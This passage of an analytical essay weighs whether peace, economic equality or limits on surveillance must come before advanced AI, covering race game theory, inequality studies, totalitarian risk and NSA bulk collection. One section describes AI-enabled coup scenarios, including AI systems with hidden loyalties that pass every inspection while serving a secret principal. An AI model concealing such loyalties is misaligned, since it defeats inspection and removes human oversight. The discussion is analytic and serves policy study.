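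Bess's main precedent is Western Europe, which was still recovering from its latest war in 1950. By 1992, when member states signed the Maastricht Treaty on European Union, war between them had become about as likely as war between the United States and Canada. Bess credits thousands of small steps over several generations. In *The Other Path to 2100*, he also considers the "realist" reply that China, the United States and Russia will keep competing for dominance.

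The realists have a point about Europe, where Germany had lost the war, American troops protected both sides, and the Soviet Union gave them a common enemy. The United States and China have nothing comparable. But the order of events in Europe also counts against the view that trust must come first. In 1951, only six years after the war, France, West Germany and four neighbours put their coal and steel industries, which they would have needed to fight each other, under a common authority. Sharing control of these industries helped to create trust between them.

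### When a rival will hold back

Many Americans who favour racing to build superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that racing would therefore be extremely dangerous.

If a rival is building a superintelligence that could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country has a reason to attack the rival's data centres before the project is finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in command would have more power at home than a democracy could check.

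Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. Others think it is closer to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. *Global, selective, or both?* uses that term for several problems of AI competition, including countries neglecting safety rules to help their own companies.

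Some invented numbers show what the difference depends on. Suppose that country A and country B each score the outcome from 0 to 100:

- Winning the race and controlling the result scores 100.
- Mutual restraint scores 80 for each.
- Living under a victorious rival scores 20.
- A great war or a loss of control scores 0 for both.

If only one country races, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If both race, they take less care, the chance rises to 60 per cent, and each is equally likely to win. The average scores are then:

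| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 80, B 80 | A 12, B 60 |
| **A races** | A 60, B 12 | A 24, B 24 |

A does better by holding back if B holds back (80 against 60), and by racing if B races (24 against 12). A's best choice is therefore to do whatever B is going to do, which makes this a trust dilemma. A needs only a modest amount of trust, since it should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 38 per cent chance that B will.

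The amount changes sharply with the danger. The next table uses the same scores and the same assumption that a two-sided race is 20 percentage points more dangerous than a one-sided race.

| Chance of disaster if one country races | If the rival holds back: hold back / race | If the rival races: hold back / race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 / 90 | 18 / 42 | Race, whatever the rival does |
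| 25% | 80 / 75 | 15 / 33 | Hold back only if at least 78% sure that the rival will |
| 40% | 80 / 60 | 12 / 24 | Hold back only if at least 38% sure that the rival will |
| 80% | 80 / 20 | 4 / 0 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

On these scores, racing is always the better choice when the danger is below 20 per cent, and restraint is always better when it is above 70 per cent. Trust matters only between those levels. A country can therefore rely on a rival's caution when the rival fears the technology enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* suggests that a shared instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible.

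Goodwill does not help much if two governments disagree about the danger. Suppose A puts it at 40 per cent and B sincerely puts it at 10 per cent. B will race, and A, knowing this, has a reason to race too. Evidence of danger that both governments believed would help A more than a better relationship with B.

Peace does change the scores, though, because friendly countries have less to fear from coming second. If living under a victorious rival scored 60 instead of 20, then at a 25 per cent danger each country would do better by holding back even if the other raced (45 against 44), so neither would need to be sure of the other's restraint. Hostility makes racing more attractive. A government that scored mutual restraint at only 50 would race against a cautious rival whenever it thought the danger was below 50 per cent.

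So peace makes restraint safe in more cases, which is a good reason to want it. But the argument that peace is necessary fails if something else can provide the missing confidence. At a 25 per cent danger, inspections that raised A's confidence in B from 50 to 80 per cent would be enough to change A's choice. Katzke and Futerman propose replacing trust with verification in this way.

They think it could work because a superintelligence project would be large and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But Bess expects advanced AI to be much easier to make and hide than nuclear weapons. If he is right, inspectors could not give A that confidence, and A would need to trust B's intentions after all.

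### If peace takes longer than AI

The most damaging objection to putting peace first is timing. In 2022 Bess expected AI to do little worse than take people's jobs for the next decade or two, and expected machines with a broad range of human abilities between about 2052 and 2072. Even on that forecast, they would arrive 78 to 98 years before his system of world government matured. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected.

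The peace treaty is not close either. Carayannis and Draper wrote that it still needed much refinement before anyone could present it to the UN Secretary-General. According to the Keio University X Dignity Center report, Harari credits the post-war taboo on conquest with helping to cut military spending from more than half of a typical ruler's budget to 6 or 7 per cent. He says that Russia's invasion of Ukraine has helped to reverse this trend.

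Those who put peace first can reply that delaying AI development would provide the time needed. Bess recommends interim measures for this purpose. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes further and would halt the advance of AI capabilities. Its preamble recognises that the treaty's stability relies on verifying every party's actions.

Waiting for Bess's system would mean a delay of 124 years, until 2150, whereas Amodei argues for an extra year or two. Even Western Europe needed four decades to get from war to union.

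Delaying advanced AI until there is peace also poses a logical problem, because rivals would have to agree on the delay while they still distrusted each other. If they can do that, trust is not a precondition for the most urgent agreement. If they cannot, there will be no delay, and advanced AI will arrive before peace does.

Governments could get around this problem by starting with a narrow agreement that each can check, then using the experience of keeping it to negotiate a wider one. Bess is sympathetic to this, since he says that the benefits of cooperation "grow by degrees" and that even small steps help right away. But if every step helps, the world doesn't have to reach a threshold of peace before it can build advanced AI safely, and his phrase "well-nigh impossible" is too strong.

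## The case that economic equality must come first

Even if the United States and China settled their differences, each country would still have to decide how fast to build AI and how much testing is enough. Some writers argue that an unequal society will decide badly because the people with the most to gain have too much influence and everyone else has stopped trusting them.

In the preprint *Inequality's contribution to global catastrophic risk* (2026), Florian Jehn and colleagues make the boldest claim, that redistributing wealth is "necessary to avoid the worst catastrophes". After reviewing research on ancient collapses and modern disasters, they argue that inequality destroys trust and makes people share less information, which makes it harder for them to act together. They think it does particular harm to democracies, which seem to invest the most in preventing global catastrophes.

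Schmidt and Juijn (2021), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, examine the possible mechanisms one at a time and claim much less. They compare good institutions to a strong immune system, which helps against germs in general, while hand-washing protects against particular ones. If equality strengthens institutions, it could reduce the danger from AI even though nobody knows exactly what form that danger will take.

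### Who decides and who gains

In an unequal country, rich people and companies can pay for lobbying and campaigns until laws and regulators serve their interests, which makes them richer still. Social scientists call this *elite capture*. *Meltdown of trust in weakly governed economies* gives the United States as a prime example. Jehn (2025), in *End Times*, adds that a state collects less tax as wealth moves to the rich, so its public services get worse and its citizens stop believing in it. Such a government would also struggle to hire people who understand the newest AI systems.

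The journalist Garrison Lovely, writing in the socialist magazine Jacobin, sees capture in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Lovely blames a pressure campaign by the technology industry. But the rich did not all oppose the bill. Elon Musk publicly supported it. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Lobbying probably weakened and delayed California's rules, but did not prevent them.

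An AI catastrophe would kill rich people too, but they may want to take more risk with AI because they expect a larger gain if everything goes well. Schmidt and Juijn cite the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, who found that doubling a household's income raises its life satisfaction by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, whether the household starts out rich or poor. The table shows the highest chance of death that each person would accept if people cared only about their own satisfaction, everybody now scored 7, and AI would either make them richer or kill them, which scores 0.

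| Income if AI goes well | Gain in satisfaction | Highest acceptable chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent higher | 0.04 points | 0.6% |
| Twice as high | 0.3 points | 4% |
| Ten times as high | 1 point | 12.5% |
| A hundred times as high | 2 points | 22% |

The assumptions are crude, but they produce a large gap between the risks that executives and workers would accept. An executive who expects to become ten times richer would accept a one in eight chance of death, while a worker who expects a 10 per cent rise would refuse any risk above about one in 170. If executives make the decision, everybody runs a risk that most people would reject.

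But sharing the gains equally would not make anyone more careful. If everybody expected to be ten times richer, workers would be as willing to gamble as executives. The most cautious government in this example would answer to people who expect to gain little. So the argument from capture is mainly an argument for spreading power, which does not require equal incomes.

Schmidt and Juijn also consider whether a rich elite might take better care of the future than a democracy would, since wealthy donors pay for much of the research on existential risk and the rich may be more patient. Schmidt and Juijn reply that a modest cut in income inequality would leave plenty of donors, and that wanting a good return on an investment is very different from caring about people in the distant future. If the public gave up its power to check the elite, it might be unable to take it back.

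### Trust, polarisation and democracy

Agreements on AI need political parties that can work together and voters who believe their government. The American constitution, for instance, requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and one party rarely holds that many seats.

The best recent evidence on trust comes from a project led by the sociologist Markus Gangl. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Social Inequality Harms the Foundations of Society* (2026) describes the team's database of over five million survey records from more than 30 Western countries, which let them follow countries from 1980 to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. They found that when income inequality rises, people in nearly every social group except the upper middle class perceive more conflict in society. In another study, people in more unequal societies were more likely to feel that politicians ignored them,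 and trusted politics less as a result.

Following the same country over time rules out explanations that never change, such as its geography or founding history, but not changes that came along with inequality, such as factory closures, which might themselves reduce trust. The results can also depend on a single choice of method. The Dutch sociologist Jonathan Mijs had found that as inequality rises, people believe more strongly that hard work pays off. When Gangl and the doctoral researcher Sven Ehmes tried to replicate this, they found the opposite. The difference was that Mijs had accounted for whether respondents had themselves moved up or down in society.

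For polarisation, Schmidt and Juijn rely on the political scientist Adam Bonica and colleagues (2013), who compared income inequality in the United States with the distance between the parties in the House of Representatives. The correlation was as high as 0.95, depending on the period, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The correlation between inequality and polarisation is weaker evidence of a causal link than it seems. Both fell for part of the twentieth century and then rose, and any two measures that do so at about the same time will be closely correlated. A line that falls steadily and then rises steadily has a correlation of 0.97 with a smooth U-shaped curve that turns at the same point, even if the two are unrelated. The data cover many years but only about one fall and one rise. Schmidt and Juijn warn that polarisation might cause inequality, or that something else might cause both,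 but they still think there is a real chance that inequality is part of the cause of polarisation.

Even if it is, polarisation has not made arms control impossible. The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19 in 1963, when American incomes were much more equal. In 2010 it still approved New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26.

Inequality may also endanger democracy. The political scientist Susan Stokes reports in Project Syndicate that the risk of democratic erosion in 2017 was about 4 per cent in Sweden, 9 per cent in the United States and 30 per cent in South Africa, the world's most unequal democracy. AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy* explains that such research accounts for national wealth and the age of the democracy, but it cannot account for every difference between countries. South Africa, for example, is unequal largely because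 of apartheid, which also damaged the country in many other ways.

If the relationship is causal, making the United States as equal as Sweden would cut its risk of democratic erosion by more than half. But even at its present level of inequality, the country had a better than nine in ten chance of avoiding erosion, so equality does not look necessary for democracy.

A study by the economist Matthew Kahn (2005) comes closest to testing how equal societies cope with disaster. It examined deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 and found that, after allowing for income per head, more equal countries had significantly lower death rates. But equality may not be the cause, since the same competent officials might both enforce building codes and collect the taxes that reduce inequality. Natural disasters are also a poor guide to AI. Governments cannot prevent earthquakes,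 so the more equal countries did better by limiting the damage. A government facing a catastrophe from AI would need to prevent it, possibly by telling its own most profitable companies to stop.

### Five thousand years of collapse

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, relies on much older evidence. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) calls states and empires "Goliaths", meaning collections of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. He considers efforts to build controllable AI useful but short-sighted. Diplomats got rid of most nuclear weapons after the 1980s, yet new arms races have begun because their causes remained.

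Kemp assembled data on 300 states over the past five millennia. Wismayer reports in *Humanity's Endgame* that signs of inequality increased before almost every decline. Houses became more unequal in size, nobles' graves filled with valuables, and rulers built more monuments. At Çatalhöyük, a settlement in what is now Turkey, people lived in similar houses and ate similar food for about a thousand years. Then the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, doubled in three centuries, and within a few more centuries the site was empty.

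Kemp's explanation is that elites compete for status and take more and more from everybody else. When a drought or a rebellion comes, they are too busy holding on to power to deal with it. This could plausibly apply to AI, because a government that depends on a few companies for growth may be slow to admit that their product is dangerous.

However, every state in history has ended, after an average of 326 years. If inequality usually increases as a state gets older, it will come before collapse even if it doesn't cause it. Kemp finds that the risk of collapse rises for the first 200 years of a state's life and then stays high, so age is a rival explanation. To separate the effects of age and inequality, he would need to compare states of the same age, some with rising inequality and some without.

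The historical record is also thin. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) notes that Kemp knows 99.99 per cent of the people who lived in those millennia are missing from it. The economist Paul Seabright is more critical in Dublin Review of Books' *Messy versus Tidy* (2026). He thinks Kemp contradicts himself, for example by saying both that corruption grows over time and that the pre-modern world offered more opportunities for it. He also warns against relying on historical narratives as guides to the future and finds Kemp's remedies distinctly utopian.

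Those remedies include a $10 million limit on personal wealth and juries of randomly chosen citizens to make major decisions. Kemp believes a jury of 100 Americans would almost certainly have rejected the first atomic bomb test if they had known about the small risk of igniting the atmosphere. Such a jury would address capture more directly than the wealth limit, because it would change who decides without changing anyone's income.

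### Inequality or the profit motive?

Lovely's main worry is the race between companies. Lovely's Jacobin essay *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) opens with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google worth about 120 billion dollars, who has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent human extinction by AI as "speciesist". In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely describes obedient advanced AI as the worker capitalists dream of, with no wages and no risk of unionising. A system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so its owners would fight any attempt to switch it off. Lovely says switching it off might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange.

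This is a good argument that profit makes the race more dangerous, but a weaker one for equality, because a country can reduce inequality without removing the profit motive. Companies still compete in countries with high taxes and generous benefits, and one that could build advanced AI would have the same commercial reasons to hurry.

Countries with economies not driven by profit have also raced to build dangerous technologies. The Soviet Union distributed income more equally than the United States, but it built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and in 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. China has markets, but its government sets many of the AI industry's priorities.

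A socialist can reply that companies keep the profits from a risky technology and leave the public to bear the harm, whereas a government has to worry about unrest if the technology puts millions of people out of work. Markets are also very good at raising money for data centres, so a planned economy might develop advanced AI more slowly. Both points have some merit, but they support regulation, liability laws or public ownership, and a country could adopt any of these while incomes remained unequal.

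### What the most careful argument concludes

Schmidt and Juijn ask whether somewhat less inequality in income after taxes and benefits, within rich countries, would be better than the present amount. They do not look for the ideal level or ask whether reducing inequality is the most effective way to protect the future. They conclude that less inequality would probably lower existential risk, but they call the argument somewhat speculative.

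One of their mechanisms concerns the growth of wisdom relative to technology. They suggest that egalitarian countries encourage solidarity, and that people who value cooperation may develop the institutions and values to handle dangerous inventions before those inventions arrive. In 2021 they expected any rapid self-improvement of AI to be some time away. A country's moral culture probably takes decades to change, so this mechanism has become less useful as AI progress has sped up.

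The effect of equality on economic growth complicates the argument further. Schmidt and Juijn found no consensus on whether inequality speeds up or slows growth. They put most weight on a study of rich countries by the economist Federico Cingano (2014), in which each one-point fall in the Gini coefficient, on a scale of 0 to 100, was associated with about 0.15 percentage points of extra growth a year. On that estimate, a five-point fall would make the economy about 20 per cent larger after 25 years than it would otherwise be. A richer country can spend more on safety but also more on data centres, and faster technological progress leaves less time to make each invention safe.

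Cingano also found that the gap between the poorest 40 per cent and everybody else slows growth, but found no such effect when the very rich got richer. Capture, by contrast, depends on fortunes at the top. A government could therefore raise the incomes of the poor and get the extra growth without reducing the influence of AI billionaires.

Robeyns (2025), in *Why Economic Inequality Should be Central to Strategies for the Future*, makes a stronger claim about a different problem, arguing that humanity cannot get much closer to ecologically sustainable development without tackling inequality directly. This may be more plausible for the environment than for AI. Billions of people would have to change how they live to protect the climate, and many will refuse if the rich do not do the same. Far fewer people build frontier AI, and a law restraining them would require little of anyone else.

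### Equality has rarely come peacefully

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel found that large falls in inequality since the Stone Age came mostly through mass-mobilisation war, revolution, the collapse of states, and plague. In Japan, the richest 1 per cent's share of all income fell from about 20 per cent in 1938 to about 6 per cent in 1945. Kemp's history also links plague to falling inequality. The Black Death killed as much as half of Europe's population and eventually reduced inequality sharply, because the surviving workers were scarce and could demand more.

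If Scheidel's pattern holds, a world that insists on both peace and much greater equality before it builds advanced AI may be unable to have both. The wars and revolutions that levelled incomes in the past are what advocates of peace want to prevent, and it would be very hard to develop a dangerous technology carefully during them.

The pattern is not inevitable. Most of the societies Scheidel studied had no income tax and no universal suffrage. In the 2000s, income inequality fell across much of Latin America without a war, by roughly three Gini points in a decade. The United States is about ten points more unequal than Sweden, so at that rate it would need more than 30 years to reach Sweden's level. Modest reductions of the kind Schmidt and Juijn recommend are possible in peacetime, but a large one would probably take longer than developing advanced AI.

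The argument for equality also implies that equality is hard to achieve. According to Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality*, a summary of an event with Kemp, elites block reform because their privileges depend on the present system. If so, reformers would have to defeat the rich politically before redistributing their wealth. But reformers with that much power could regulate AI companies without redistributing wealth first.

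### AI as a cause of inequality

Some economists worry more about the opposite, that AI makes societies unequal. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which AI breaks the institutions that keep societies democratic and fairly equal. During the industrial revolution, machines took over physical tasks and people moved into work that required intelligence. Once AI can do that work as well, people may have no other work to move into. One company can also sell the same system all over the world, and governments will protect it because it matters for national security.

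In Carvalho's scenario, governments desperate for growth exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics, and eventually partner with the security services. They could then punish a whole country by cutting off its access to AI. This part of the scenario assumes that rivals cannot catch up cheaply, but Chinese laboratories are now only months behind American ones.

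Until now, the rich have needed workers, soldiers and customers, which has given ordinary people some bargaining power. Carvalho suggests that governments built welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolutions. If machines can work and fight, elites will have less reason to pay for schools or pensions.

Two other works from 2025 develop the same idea. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need human labour, so people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces their labour, even if no AI rebels. Drago and Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. Rulers who live off oil revenue often neglect their citizens because they do not need their taxes, and rulers who live off AI might do the same.

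In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell links this to the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing unless something interrupts it. Trammell thinks Piketty was probably wrong about the past, because machines were worth little without workers to operate them. As the rich accumulated machines, workers became scarcer relative to machines and their wages rose. If machines can operate themselves, accumulating them will no longer raise wages this way, and Piketty is probably right about the future.

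Recent figures show growing wealth at the top but do not establish that AI is the cause. In *Democracy at risk*, Brown Solà cites the charity Oxfam's estimate that the world's 3,000 or so billionaires gained 2.5 trillion dollars in 2025. Some of that presumably came from shares in AI companies, but Oxfam's total does not separate out those gains, and wealth at the top was growing long before the AI boom.

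### Tax the winners afterwards?

If AI creates enormous wealth, governments could redistribute it later, when there is far more to share. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks this is pretty likely. His Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* responds to an essay predicting that once AI does all the work, nobody will be able to work their way up and today's rich will stay on top forever. Alexander argues that voters who oppose wealth taxes now might feel differently about immortal, unemployed billionaires. A tax that keeps fortunes growing more slowly than the economy would eventually bring equality.

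Suppose that after advanced AI the economy grows by 20 per cent a year and investments return 25 per cent. A billionaire who reinvests everything will double his share of the economy about every 17 years. If he pays a yearly tax of 10 per cent on his whole fortune, it will grow by only 12.5 per cent a year, and his share will halve about every 11 years. His children would still be very rich, but his distant descendants would not.

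Alexander sees little point in campaigning for a wealth tax before advanced AI arrives, because powerful politicians have already tried hard and failed. He would rather make sure that the government is still a democracy afterward, since he thinks a democracy would naturally introduce such a tax. To help protect democracy, for example, the American government could ask companies whether their AI systems are instructed to obey the company or the government when the two conflict.

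Carvalho's scenario is the main reason to doubt this plan. A democracy can tax its richest citizens only while they still need it or cannot defy it. Voluntary promises are a poor substitute. OpenAI capped its investors' returns at 100 times their money and pledged the rest to its nonprofit arm. Lovely pointed out on This Is Hell!'s *Can Humanity Survive AI?* that nothing could force the company to keep this promise. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

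Equal incomes therefore look more like a goal for advanced AI than a precondition for building it. The precondition may instead be a government with the power and the laws to tax and regulate the owners of AI. Such laws would be easier to win now, while companies still need their workers, than after machines can do those workers' jobs, when a strike would cost employers almost nothing.

Public pressure for these laws may come late, however. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 62 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28 per cent expected a major effect on themselves.

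## The case against surveillance

The strongest objection to worldwide surveillance is that it might keep one bad government in power for centuries. Countries can usually undo their mistakes when voters remove a bad government, or when a dictator dies and somebody milder takes over, but worldwide surveillance might prevent such changes.

The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan uses "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake human behaviour as well as stay in power, and that use terror on a huge scale to do it. In the twentieth century, such governments killed more than 100 million civilians, about 65 million of them in Mao's China.

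### Why a world tyranny might never fall

Hitler lost power only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and Caplan points out that their rule was very secure even while they starved millions of people. Their successors eased the terror. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms went further than he intended and ended the Soviet Union. Caplan thinks top officials lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

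A regime can hide that example from its officials by isolating the country. But then it also misses foreign ideas, and eventually falls so far behind that its neighbours could remove it at little risk. North Korea is a partial exception. It has existed since 1948, its rulers have twice passed power from father to son, and its nuclear weapons now make an invasion very dangerous.

A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. Its officials would have no better country to compare with their own, and it could stagnate indefinitely without a rival overtaking it.

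Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that such a government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He must therefore give the world at most about a 20 per cent chance of uniting, since 25 per cent of 20 per cent is 5 per cent. He admits that the figures involve guesswork. In a 2008 blog post on Econlib, he writes that he has never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

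Caplan thinks that cameras in every home would help a regime root out dissent but would probably not make it last longer. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep a nation afraid. The real threat came from sceptics inside the party, who behaved like loyal officials until they reached the top. Caplan worries more about inventions that could expose these sceptics, such as brain scans, or keep a dictator alive indefinitely than about cameras.

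This distinction between watching people and reading their minds looks weaker now than in 2008. An AI system with 30 years of recordings of an official might notice doubts he had never put into words. Bostrom's scheme for global governance would also provide the other ingredient, an authority over every country.

In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours says a stable totalitarian regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competitors, internal resistance and social change. No totalitarian state has come close, but the charity thinks AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons might soon make it possible.

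Caplan doubts that a country could use AI to conquer the world, because modern communications would end its monopoly too quickly. The small gap between American and Chinese laboratories supports his view. But if AI made research ten times faster, a lead of six months would equal five years of progress at the earlier speed.

### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom concedes much of this. He calls a surveillance system kept mostly switched off "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone would only have to switch it on. He quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, who in 2013 imagined a law putting cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for many years, but Sanchez thought such a system would be hard to dismantle and "too potent a tool of control" if it reached the wrong hands. He was worried about people who panic, or who trust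 too much in their own ability to judge the public good in secret, as well as people with bad intentions.

Bostrom also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest group captured it, the new rulers might never let anyone try a different system and show that it worked better.

Having many separate countries can limit the harm done when a government becomes tyrannical, as an example with invented numbers shows. If every government had a 1 per cent chance each year of falling to tyrants, about two of 193 countries would fall each year, and the rest would remain as refuges and rivals. A single world government with the same odds would more likely than not fall within 69 years, and nobody would live outside it.

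A worldwide surveillance system would also attract the people it was meant to stop. A plotter who could not hide from it would have a strong reason to get a job in it, where he could shield other plotters or blackmail his enemies.

### Rule without helpers

Tyrants have always needed many people to carry out their orders. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people full time to watch a little over 16 million, roughly one for every 180. At that ratio, a world government would need more than 45 million staff, not counting informants. Any of them might leak, work slowly or refuse orders. When Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

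AI could remove this protection. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of Forethought, argue that a small group could seize power without winning over soldiers and officials if AI did their jobs. One of their worries is hidden loyalty, where an army might buy an AI system that passed every inspection but still served the person who had secretly arranged its training. A head of state could also openly order AI systems that obeyed him rather than the law. Davidson discusses the paper's argument in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

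In Bostrom's Panopticon, an officer reviews each alert before anybody acts on it, and that officer could refuse to cooperate. A government that replaced its officers with AI would save a lot of money and would also remove the people most likely to disobey it.

There are early signs of this in China, though they are a long way from a police force without people. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

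AI could also make refusal more reliable. If a developer trains a system to reject orders that break the constitution, every copy will reject them, whereas some soldiers in any army will obey. But much depends on who writes the rules. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department, which had demanded permission for every lawful use, declared the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within a day, though it said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Even when a company refuses, as the KGB officers did, a government can often find another supplier.

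### What bulk collection achieved

The objection that mass surveillance threatens liberty would be weaker if it reliably stopped attacks. The most thorough public test of whether it does concerns American telephone records. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting the records of nearly all calls handled by certain American telephone companies. The records included phone numbers and the times and lengths of calls, but not what was said.

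Analysts could search for a number once one of 22 officials had found reasonable suspicion that it was connected to terrorism. They could then look up everyone in contact with that number, everyone in contact with those people, and everyone in contact with *them*. If each person had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one suspicious number would lead to about a million others.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, reported on the programme in January 2014. Its chairman, David Medine, told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014) that the board had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The programme mostly duplicated the FBI's own work. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an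 attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, under which the companies kept the records until the NSA asked for them. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail*, reports that the new programme produced only one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019. The NSA suspended it in early 2019 because of problems complying with the rules.

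These results do not prove that a better system would fail. A camera that watches people's hands would reveal far more than telephone records, which show who called whom. Terrorist plots in the United States were also rare, so even an excellent programme would have had few to find. But the board's next report, in July 2014, concluded that a programme that targeted particular foreigners abroad, instead of starting with everybody as the telephone programme did, had helped to discover and disrupt specific plots.

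Medine testified that the board had seen no evidence of deliberate misuse by the NSA, whose breaches of the rules came mostly from the programme's size and complexity. But the government stretched the law. Congress had allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation, and the government used this power to give the NSA almost everybody's records, on the theory that all of them were relevant. The board concluded that the law did not authorise the programme, and a majority of its five members wanted to end it.

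Americans could debate their government's mass surveillance only because Edward Snowden broke the rules by leaking classified documents. Oversight of that surveillance has since proved fragile. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum.

### What surveillance does to everyone else

Medine expected bulk collection to discourage people from lawful activities they wanted to keep private, such as talking to a journalist. This *chilling effect* is hard to measure because people rarely report what they have decided not to do.

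The legal scholar Jon Penney looked for a chilling effect from surveillance in Wikipedia traffic. He counted monthly views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 English-language articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) reports that average monthly views fell by 19.5 per cent after Snowden's disclosures, from about 2.7 million to 2.2 million.

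People might already have been losing interest in terrorism or Wikipedia, so Penney fitted one trend to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them at that point. *Recent research* (2017), in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper *The Signpost*, reports an immediate drop in views of over 30 per cent, and notes that he ran the same analysis on traffic to all Wikipedia articles as a check. *Chilling Effects* (2016), from Citizen Lab, where Penney was a fellow, adds that views fell more for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive.

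Penney had no true control group, since the whole world heard the news at the same time. Some of the readers who stayed away may have been plotters. But these articles drew 81 million views in 32 months, and nearly all must have come from people with ordinary reasons to read about terrorism.

Making people afraid of their government is itself dangerous. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and thinks totalitarian regimes are prone to such mistakes partly because people are afraid to report bad news. A government that scared AI engineers into keeping quiet would not hear from the people most likely to notice that a system was dangerous. But Caplan grants that these regimes can deal effectively with dangers they take seriously. Stalin got the atomic bomb very quickly by making it the economy's top priority.

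The best evidence that AI helps a government suppress protest comes from Beraja and colleagues, who matched reports of local unrest in China with local police purchases of facial recognition. Purchases rose sharply in the three months after an episode of unrest.

Testing whether the cameras worked was harder, because police buy the most technology where they expect the most trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside police control. In places where the police already had more AI, weather that usually encourages unrest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems were responsible, rather than some general feature of places that buy a lot of AI. The economists do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on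 AI.

They also found that contracts following unrest helped the suppliers. Two years after its first such contract, a firm had produced about 49 per cent more software products, including products for ordinary customers. Paying for worldwide surveillance could therefore bring advanced AI sooner, which would be a problem for anyone who wants the surveillance in place first.

Recent cases show how readily governments find new uses for such tools. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended one. The same month, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas and revoke the visas of those it flagged. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, apparently linked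 to the Chinese government, who wanted help with a proposal to track Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records.

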